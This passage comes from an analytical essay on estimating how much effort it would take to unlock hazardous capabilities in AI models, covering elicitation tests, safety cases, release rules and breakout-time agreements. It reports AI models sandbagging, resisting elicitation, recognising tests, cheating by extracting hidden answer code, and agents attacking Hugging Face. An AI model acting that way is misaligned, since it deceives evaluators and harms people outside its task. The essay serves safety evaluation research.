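Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, ordinary prompts still didn't produce pictures of women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, but adjusting the model's internal activity did. They suggest that generative models in general acquire some abilities before ordinary prompts can reveal them. The evidence for this general claim is thin, since it comes from image generators and simple combinations of two or three properties. But the results show that hidden abilities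 can arise without a password lock, which the password experiments can't show.

### From planted abilities to natural ones

A planted ability is probably easier to recover than a natural one, partly because researchers usually add the lock at the end, by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much this matters by training tiny models of 18 million parameters on a toy task, some with the lock in place from the start. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small. Nobody has repeated the comparison on a model of realistic size.

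The researchers had also trained most of their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability. The ability was therefore recent and well practised, and may have been easier to elicit than one picked up incidentally during pre-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives related evidence from 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. An automated tool could work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from a model's internal activity, even on unrelated text. Training on a broad mixture of data would leave much fainter traces, so methods that examine internal activity may work less well on ordinary models than on models with planted abilities.

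A weak lock also makes a poor test of the method that opens it. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a success may show only how weak the lock was. They propose three requirements for a useful test model:

- It should underperform only where the people checking it couldn't find the answer themselves.
- It should keep doing so when testers try to elicit the ability.
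- It should still have the ability, so that a failure to recover it shows a weakness in the method.

The last requirement is easy to check with a password. When a model has no password, Finke and colleagues look for the correct answer in its private reasoning, but this can miss knowledge that the model doesn't write down.

The experiments also depend on having good examples. In the 2024 programming task, the researchers used only problems that GPT-4 could solve and took its solutions as examples. The auditors in the AISI game used solutions from a stronger model. For a hazardous task at the limit of what any model can do, no stronger model exists, so an expert would have to write the example. At $100 an hour, two weeks of work on one example would cost $8,000, far more than the training. For open-ended work such as research, Taylor and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to produce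 a good example.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but its results on planted models may be too optimistic. The locked models imitated a weak model that had itself learned from the strong model's answers, so they still got some problems right. A natural model might never produce the hidden behaviour by chance. A capable model might also work against its training. Finke and colleagues have produced models that resist some kinds of elicitation, as have Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) in *Exploration Hacking*.

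Password locks also imitate only one of the reasons a model can fail. A locked model is most like the refusing model in the earlier thought experiment, and testing it doesn't show how much effort it takes to supply missing practice or knowledge.

To calibrate that part of the measurement, researchers would need models that they know lack an ability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could be a starting point, because the team knows which documents it removed and has unfiltered versions for comparison. If a procedure raises a filtered model's score as quickly as a locked model's, the filtered model is probably learning the answers from the examples, as happened in tic-tac-toe.

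## What a failed attempt to unlock a capability proves

If a team brings a model to the hazard threshold in 100 hours, the effort needed is at most 100 hours. The team may have been lucky, but its success still shows that the threshold can be reached with that much work. A failure after 100 hours shows much less. The effort needed might be 101 hours or a million, or even ten if the team overlooked a method that would have worked on the second day.

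Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the same asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A test can establish a lower limit on a model's capability, but not an upper limit. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws in a test covering one common kind. With new scaffolding built by another team, the same model exploited 71 per cent of them with one attempt each and all of them with several.

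Experts can also overturn their own negative findings. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. The case concerned a product's security rather than a model's hidden abilities, but a report written after the first analysis would have recorded that the weaknesses were unusable.

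### The argument from failure

Developers still rely on failed attempts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and the nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, even without safeguards. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and attaches "defeaters", reasons each might fail.

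For unlocking effort, the argument starts from the fact that testers with a stated budget failed to bring a model to the threshold on a proxy task. It concludes that attackers with the same budget won't get dangerous help from the model either. That step needs five premises:

1. The testers are at least as able as the attackers.
2. Nobody can do the harm with a model that fails the proxy task.
3. The training could have found the model's best way of doing the task.
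4. The model was not underperforming on purpose.
5. Methods and access will stay as they were during the test.

### Testers who stand in for attackers

In what Redwood Research calls "human-bounding elicitation", a red team stands in for the people who might misuse a model, and its best result is taken as the most those people could achieve. Whether this works depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with theirs. In the earlier example, the hundred contractors will stay ahead of the lone terrorists even as new methods appear, because they can read the same publications.

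Testers lose their lead over attackers when the attackers include the whole research community, as they do with open weights. Barnett and Thiergart write that testers of a closed model can have two advantages: a version without safety training, and permission to fine-tune it. Attackers gain both if the weights are published or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart also cite experts who believe that a determined state could steal a leading company's weights. A state's specialists are hard to assess because information about their capabilities is secret. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have better training data than any tester, such as a private collection of software flaws.

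One reply is that a state with such resources may find it easier to do the harm directly than to use them to improve a model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for models that aren't much better than people, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper or allows them on a new scale. Goemans and colleagues suggest a second reply, which is to set the threshold low enough that a model could do somewhat better in an attacker's hands and still not be dangerous.

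Testers also need to know when to stop. When the threat is the most skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to repeat rounds of prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding until further work brings little gain, and ideally until no known method seems likely to bring a large one. But small gains show only that the team has exhausted the methods it tried. The team that recorded 5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo could have seen its gains shrink without thinking of the scaffolding that produced 71 per cent.

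Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear place to stop. It describes trying harder than a likely attacker as too conservative and a poor use of effort, and calls the right amount an open question. That is a reasonable view of how to use staff time, but a team that does less than an attacker would cannot rely on the first premise. It needs a substitute, such as an estimate of what the missing effort would have added.

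Outsiders usually can't check whether the premise holds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company's policy a score of 75 per cent for linking its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The policy doesn't specify what those resources are or how much computing power the company uses for fine-tuning.

### Whether the harm requires the proxy task

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the task is necessary for the harm. Suppose the proxy is finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software. A model could fail and still be dangerous, because an attacker could buy a flaw and use the model only for the rest of the attack. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The attacker in the gpt-oss study, who has a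 million dollars, could afford that.

Testers can therefore learn more from a failure on an easy task than from one on a hard task. If every route to the harm includes the same easy step, a model that can't do that step can't cause the harm alone. A failure on a hard task is weaker evidence, because an attacker might find a route that avoids it. But leading models now pass most of the easy tests. Axios reports that many of them score highly on routine cyber tests, which makes their abilities hard to measure.

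Goemans and colleagues start from the least demanding scenario for similar reasons. They ask whether a model could raise someone with technical skills but no security expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. If it can't, they think more demanding scenarios are unlikely to be a concern. To set the pass mark, testers would need to know how both non-experts of this kind and apprentices score with only an internet search.

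They admit that this is hard to do well. Volunteers in a study may not be as motivated as real attackers, and governments keep some attack methods secret. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Having outsiders approve the tasks would help with that last problem.

Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that narrowly misses the pass mark on every part of a task might pick up the missing skill from material in its prompt. Five scores of 55 against a threshold of 60 are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than five scores of 5.

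### Strategies that training might miss

Fine-tuning often teaches a model to imitate people's solutions, but a model may do better with methods that no person would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, according to Redwood Research. Training an agent to work like the experts could remove a habit that helps it. The agent might then score lower than it would for an attacker who let it work in its own way.

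Testers cannot write training examples of something that nobody knows how to do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered. Reinforcement learning lets a model look for its own strategies, but there may be too many to search.

Redwood Research replies that imitation may still work for a model that is somewhat better than its teachers, because an expert can spend a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testers need to consider only what human attackers could get out of the model. If the testers missed a strategy that no attacker would find either, their conclusion still holds. That seems fair when there are few attackers, but when thousands of people are experimenting with an open-weight model, one of them may find the strategy by accident and publish it.

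### A model that holds back

A model might also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In an essay, Redwood Research lists three signs that a model probably didn't: it is unable to work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. When Redwood Research published the essay, it thought that models were not yet capable of sandbagging on chosen tasks.

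The first of those signs has become much weaker. AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use. METR (2026) saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment during an evaluation in June. Testers can no longer assume that a leading model doesn't know when it is being tested, though neither finding shows that a model sandbagged.

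Fine-tuning should remove sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the practice tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, with five used for practice and five for the final test. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the final test, training has no sandbagging to correct, much as with Oak in the auditing game.

If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, though, its scores on them will look odd, and training is likely to correct a model that sandbags on many. This protects testers only when they know roughly what score to expect, which they often don't for a new and dangerous skill. During reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests having people propose strategies and check that the model really tries them.

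Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to misuse, possibly because an attacker would have to overcome it too. But a model that recognises tests might underperform in them and then perform at full capability for an attacker.

### Conditions that change

Even a sound conclusion applies only to the methods available at the time, since the effort needed to unlock a capability falls as methods improve. Redwood Research therefore proposes repeating the tests periodically and leaving a safety margin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that other safety-critical industries continue evaluating safety after release.

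A written case can also state when it expires. Google DeepMind has argued that its models cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that such a case list the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or new information about threats. The case should also specify the model version, uses and capability levels it covers.

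The necessary margin depends on how long the claim has to hold. Suppose the effort halves every six months, as in the earlier example, and a company wants to claim that unlocking its model will still take at least 1,000 hours when it runs its next test in six months. Its testers would have to work for 2,000 hours now without unlocking the model. A company can't recall an open-weight model if a later test succeeds, so the margin has to cover the model's useful life. For five years, or ten halvings, the testers would have to fail after about a million hours of work, which would cost about $100 million at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

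Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can choose such margins well, because dangerous abilities may arrive together with their warning signs. A recent failed forecast by AISI supports their doubt. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two versions of GPT-6 Astra succeeded. The setup error helped the Astra models, and these were new models rather than better ways of using an old one. Still, experienced test builders made a forecast that proved wrong within the year.

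Barnett and Thiergart agree with Redwood Research that tests could in principle rule out misuse by attackers weaker than the testers, but they think current tests are extremely unlikely to be thorough enough. The testers' failure to unlock a capability is the most convincing evidence that attackers will fail too if the model is closed, the attackers are unskilled, and the task is simple and necessary for the harm. It is very weak evidence if the model's weights are open and anyone in the world could be an attacker.

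### What ten failures show

Suppose that ten teams of equal skill each spend 100 hours on a model, work independently and all fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten teams, this gives a limit of about 26 per cent. If the true chance were higher than that, ten failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The table shows how slowly the limit falls. Labour is priced at $100 an hour.

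| Failed attempts of 100 hours | Highest plausible chance per attempt | Cost of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $10,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $30 million |

By this calculation, a single failed attempt, such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss in cybersecurity, proves almost nothing. Any conclusion from it has to rest on how good the team was.

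Even a very low chance of success per attempt may be too high if many people try. If a thousand independent attackers each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a group of attackers has less than a 5 per cent chance of any success, testers would need about 58 failed attempts for every attacker. For a thousand attackers, that is 58,000 attempts, which would cost $580 million at $10,000 each.

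The calculation also covers only attempts of 100 hours. To extend it to longer attempts, testers have to assume a shape for the curve S(e), the share of attempts that haven't succeeded by effort e. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the ten teams' 1,000 hours without success put an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on that hourly chance. At that limit, someone who worked for a 2,000-hour year could have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding.

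All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In reality, a few groups are much more skilled than the rest. If one of a thousand attackers is certain to succeed and the other 999 have no chance, the average chance is still 0.1 per cent, but at least one success is certain rather than 63 per cent likely. Ten teams hired from the 999 would fail however often they repeated the test.

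Shared methods distort the figures as well. If all ten test teams follow the same published guide and the guide doesn't work, they have in effect made one attempt, and the limit rises from 26 back to 95 per cent. Attackers share methods too, which can make any success less likely. If all thousand depend on one method that has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the probability of any success is 0.1 per cent, but if the method works, all thousand succeed. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth without knowing how alike the attempts are.

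Testers with imperfect tests will also tend to place a model too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, imagine a single scale of danger and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can fall short but never overshoot. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with a detection rate r per level, the chance of missing a model that is d levels past the threshold is

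e^(−r·d).

With a rate of 1, the tests miss 61 per cent of models half a level past the threshold and 14 per cent of those two levels past it. On average, the estimate is one level too low. These numbers are only an illustration because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to measure how sensitive real tests are.

### What would make a failure informative

Several teams should make the attempt separately, and their scores should be close together. If ten teams from the same pool all score between 41 and 44, and the threshold is 60, another team of that kind probably won't reach it. If they score between 15 and 55, it might. In either case, a later team could beat the best of the ten scores. Each of eleven similar teams is equally likely to score highest, so the eleventh has a 9 per cent chance of setting a new record. If a thousand more teams tried instead of one, the chance of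 a new record would be 99 per cent. It is therefore more useful to ask how far above the old record a new one could be.

Each team should publish its budget in computing, money and skilled hours, and the rule it used to decide when to stop. It should choose the rule beforehand, because a team that hopes for a failure could otherwise stop at a convenient moment. AISI has released a program called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. It helps teams decide how many times to run a test, but it can't show whether a different method would do better. Goemans and colleagues also want independent reviewers to see the records of individual runs.

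The teams should try their methods on control models whose abilities the organisers already know. Suppose a model has an even chance of having a hidden ability. If a team's method finds the ability in eight of ten control models that have it, a failure on the real model lowers the probability from 50 to 17 per cent. If the method finds it in only four of ten, the probability falls only to 38 per cent. Abilities planted in the controls are probably easier to recover than natural ones, so the true reduction would be smaller. Some controls should lack the ability, to show whether the method is teaching it rather than uncovering it.

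A report should also give the score at each level of effort, because a score that rose steadily to 55 is much more worrying than one that stayed at 5.

Finally, the result needs a range of error that includes the effect of the testers' own choices. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large that effect can be. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

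| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon, hours | 95% range, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 | none given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The range in the first row excludes both of the other estimates, so reporting only that row would have greatly understated the uncertainty. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Cheating also breaks Bova and colleagues' assumption that an estimate can never be too high.

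### Why a safe can have a rating

Safe ratings are useful without meeting all these conditions. A safe that lasts 30 minutes against the tools used for the TL-15 rating is better than one that lasts 15, and a shop can decide whether the difference is worth the price. People don't generally take the rating to mean that a burglar will need 15 minutes, or that doubling it will halve the number of burglaries, since those outcomes depend on what is inside, who wants it and how soon the police arrive.

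Testers could rate models in the same way. They might report that a model stayed below the threshold against a team of three engineers with a stated set of methods, 100 hours and $10,000 of computing. That result would remain true whatever attackers did later, and testers could compare it fairly with results for other models that faced the same team and methods. But the ranking of models can change with the tools, as it did for the two versions of Qwen3-4B that Ehghaghi and colleagues compared, so a rating based on one method could put models in the wrong order.

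An open-weight model is more like a safe that a burglar has taken home. He can work on it for months without fear of the police, so a rating in minutes is weak evidence of whether he will get in. Unlike an opened safe, an unlocked model can also be copied, so one person's success can give others access.

### How little time outside testers get

The cyber threshold quoted earlier assumes that an attacker works for three months, or about 500 hours. Outside testers often get a week. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had only a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

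About a dozen people could match the attacker's 500 hours in a week, but some work can't be done in parallel. If each training run takes a few days and depends on the result of the last, the attacker has time for twenty or more runs, while the testers have time for one or two. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build suitable scaffolding or repeat failed tests. If testing takes longer, though, the company may change the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one outsiders tested.

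Limited access is as much of a problem as limited time. Outside testers can often only send requests and read the answers, so they can't fine-tune the model, which rules out most of the experiments that measure unlocking effort. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that pre-release access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

Testers' access seems to have got worse during 2026. In July some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. In September, according to unnamed sources cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI got no early access to several new models from the two companies. The sources said that the White House wanted American authorities to test the models first. AISI's director has confirmed that no organisation outside the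 United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Even an investigation of a serious incident can be short. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the investigators couldn't send requests to the model involved. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

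Some outsiders have recently had more time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month, from 16 February to 16 March, assessing how four companies use AI agents internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November with four organisations to work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, or about 4,000 hours if they work full time. That would be enough for a serious attempt to unlock a hazardous capability, but the team's task is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers.

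## Using measures of effort in release decisions and rules

The negotiators of the Iran deal wanted a breakout time longer than inspectors would need to notice cheating and governments would need to react. A company or a regulator can apply the same rule to an AI model:

B > D + R,

where B is the breakout time, D is the time it takes to detect an attempt, and R is the time it takes to stop it. Whether anyone can satisfy the rule depends mostly on who holds the weights.

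### A closed model gives its developer time to react

Suppose an attacker needs six hours to get past a closed model's safeguards, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5. If the company notices the failed attempts after two hours and blocks the account an hour later, the attack fails. If staff review suspicious accounts once a week, the attacker will probably have finished before anyone looks.

These times vary, so comparing their averages isn't enough. Suppose attackers need six hours on average, the company stops them after two hours on average, and neither event becomes more or less likely as time passes. The attacker then finishes first in 2 ÷ (6 + 2), or 25 per cent, of cases. To cut that to 5 per cent, the company would have to stop attackers after about 19 minutes on average. A cautious company would therefore compare a fast attacker's time with a slow response time.

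The company can still act after a bypass succeeds. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours to take over the network. An attacker who first spends six hours on the bypass needs about 21 hours in total, and the company can interrupt the attack at any point before that. Someone planning a biological weapon might want the model's help for months, which gives the company more time to notice, though it can't take back answers the model has already given.

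Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for developing and releasing models, contained a similar rule. Before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix bypasses quickly enough to keep them from adding much to an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy didn't specify how many hours a red team had to spend without success. Anthropic explained that a sensible threshold depends partly on how well it monitors the model and how fast it can react.

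Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes its October 2024 plans for responding to misuse. In one possible setup, a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. When staff learn of a new bypass, they start work on a fix, and if they can't apply one immediately, they adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

Close monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Monitoring also does not help if someone steals the weights.

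### With open weights, the response has to come from society

Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 policy that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the company's safeguard tests.

Since a developer can't monitor or recall such a model, the response has to come from defences outside the company. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model might exploit, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Such defences can take months or years to build, and they have to be ready before the first group unlocks the model. The rule becomes

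B > P,

where B is the time from today until the fastest group anywhere succeeds, and P is the time from today until the defences are ready.

Suppose a developer estimates that unlocking its model would take 4,000 hours of skilled work today, that the effort halves every six months, and that someone is willing to spend 500 hours. The effort falls to 500 hours after three halvings, or 18 months. If the defences need 24 months, the model fails the test. To pass, it would have needed a starting estimate of more than 8,000 hours.

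Postponing the release by six months wouldn't help, because methods would improve in the meantime. The effort would have fallen to 2,000 hours by the day of release, and the breakout would still come 18 months after the original estimate. The developer would have to keep the weights private until the defences were ready. Even that would gain no time if another developer had already published a similar model.

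### What current rules require

The main company policies define dangerous levels of capability and require enough effort in testing to find out whether a model has reached them. They don't set a threshold for the effort needed to unlock those capabilities.

Anthropic's early policy came closest to putting a number on that effort. The table shows how its requirements changed.

| Version | Effort in testing | Timing |
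|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 1 per cent of computing, for elicitation | new tests every three months |
| 2.2, May 2025 | enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | new tests after a fourfold rise in effective computing, or six months of better elicitation |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "significant effort" | a Risk Report every three to six months |

Version 1.0 also required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. The company had already found that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer.

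"Effective compute" in version 2.2 combines the amount of training compute with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means that the new model performs as if the old one had been trained with four times the compute. The six-month limit covered fine-tuning, scaffolding and other elicitation methods that improve while the model stays the same. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Repeatedly measuring the effort needed to unlock a capability in the same model could provide one. If that effort had fallen by half since the last test, the company would know that it should re-examine the earlier result.

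The 2025 policy required testers to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, and therefore to test versions without safety training. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and forecast informally how much better the model would do by the next round of tests. A model passed only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in methods that a moderately resourced group could use. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as dangerous. In effect, the policy required a safety margin measured in effort, but it didn't require anyone to state the size of that margin.

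Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the fourfold or six-month triggers. Regular Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable one. A new way of eliciting capabilities from an old model therefore doesn't trigger a separate analysis, though it would belong in the next regular report.

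One of the new thresholds does describe the resources of an actor, in this case a well-resourced team developing a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold does not specify how much work it would take to give a model this ability.

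For models past this threshold, Anthropic recommends making it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could bypass the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. This is a requirement about effort, but it again includes no number. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, uses two levels of capability, High and Critical. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation result as a lower bound. It plans to run frequent tests that need few resources, along with less frequent, more rigorous "deep dives". The post also notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. An outsider therefore can't tell how much work a deep dive involves.

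OpenAI has acted without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, a judgment that OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases on internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's subsequent work on stronger monitoring and containment partly to the attack on Hugging Face. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. Much of this work was meant to contain models that act on their own, which is a different problem from misuse. But the case shows that a company can make a costly decision because it cannot rule out a danger,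 without estimating how much effort would reveal it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels, and the company's researchers consider how much elicitation is enough an open question. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should match the elicitation ability of realistic misusers. The code uses that ability as a standard for testing, but doesn't base a release limit on it.

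The clearest demand for measuring effort is in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. Under the template, a developer can rule out a dangerous capability by finding a simpler task that the capability requires and showing that the model is "robustly not" able to do it. The model has to fail even after the kind of effort that a malicious person with the full weights and code might make. METR also wants developers to measure how scores change with elicitation effort. This would give them most of the data needed to set an effort threshold, but the template's own thresholds are levels of capability.

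### Whether companies test their most capable versions

A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models because they don't test versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. When he wrote, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and he found little public evidence that it was doing so. In the comments, someone who had helped start this kind of safety testing in 2022 recalled warning that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

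Another commenter replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolding for it. This does limit what any test before release can show. But companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and, according to a further comment, don't seem to test those either.

In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI did roughly what the post proposes, at least for one open-weight release. Anthropic answered a related complaint in its 2024 review, admitting that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, but judging the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. An Anthropic employee was more exact in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were far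 enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

This is a reasonable defence for a weak model. It becomes less convincing as models improve, because a company then needs to know how much the missing work would have added. By February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

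### Agreements built on breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would use breakout time to set the terms of an international pause in AI development. Governments would ban dangerous models and also models from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach a dangerous level too quickly. The proposal counts two capabilities as dangerous: improving AI without human help, and enabling attacks with biological weapons. It would keep such a team at least two to three years away from either.

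The long target is meant to allow for error. If the real breakout time is a third of the estimate, a three-year target leaves a year to react, while a one-year target leaves only four months. The proposal also assumes that progress speeds up as models help build their successors. A cap at 80 per cent of the dangerous level could therefore leave much less than a fifth of the total time.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted level of capability or by limiting how many chips any one group may hold. If a more efficient training method leaked, governments could tighten either limit and even order the destruction of existing weights. The proposal suggests that GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest models may already be too capable to keep.

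Open-weight models make the target hard to reach. According to the proposal, the leading closed models are one to two years from fully automated AI research, and open-weight models are six to eight months behind them. At the current pace, open-weight models would get there in about 1.5 to 2.7 years, so the breakout time could be shorter than two years even if every company destroyed its closed models. Most of the extra time would have to come from limits on chips, which are more practical to track than downloaded model weights.

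Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to show why such a pause could become less stable even if neither side visibly cheats. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it waited a year, it would have more computing power and need only 8.6 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries would be the same.

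A fixed standard for detection can therefore fail partway through an agreement. If a follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met a one-year standard, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring the two countries would be willing to pay for. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating without a response, and 1.0 from an open race. If p is the chance that the other side detects cheating in time, cheating doesn't pay when

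3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to achieve the same chance of detection in fewer months, so monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between keeping the agreement and racing.

| Months into the pause | Time to catch up, months | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
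| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 shortly before month 19. After that, the countries could still deter each other, but neither would think the agreement worth the money. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until almost month 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from ever starting. If each country also needs two months to restart its own work after an alarm, the limit comes before month 11.

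Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and makes up the values each country attaches to winning, so the dates, including month 19, are not forecasts. The more general result requires only that computing power grows and the gap stays the same. It would apply less to the September proposal, because it limits chips, but leaked training methods could shorten the time in the same way.

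A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a low standard for protection. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. The rule B > D + R is stricter because it is meant to leave enough time to stop the attempt. Deterrence would be a poor substitute for stopping the attempt when the actor is a small group that doesn't expect to bargain with anyone.

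Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. An Off Switch would mainly shorten the time needed for detection and response, while a cap on capability lengthens the breakout time. An agreement could include both. A government that can react within a month could safely permit more capable models than one that needs a year.

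### The case for effort thresholds

Suppose a regulator blocks any model that scores 60 or more on a hazardous task. One model scores 10 but would reach 65 after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Another scores 45 and would need a year of specialist work to reach 60. The second looks more worrying on ordinary scores. A threshold based on effort would block the first, before anyone had seen it perform the task well.

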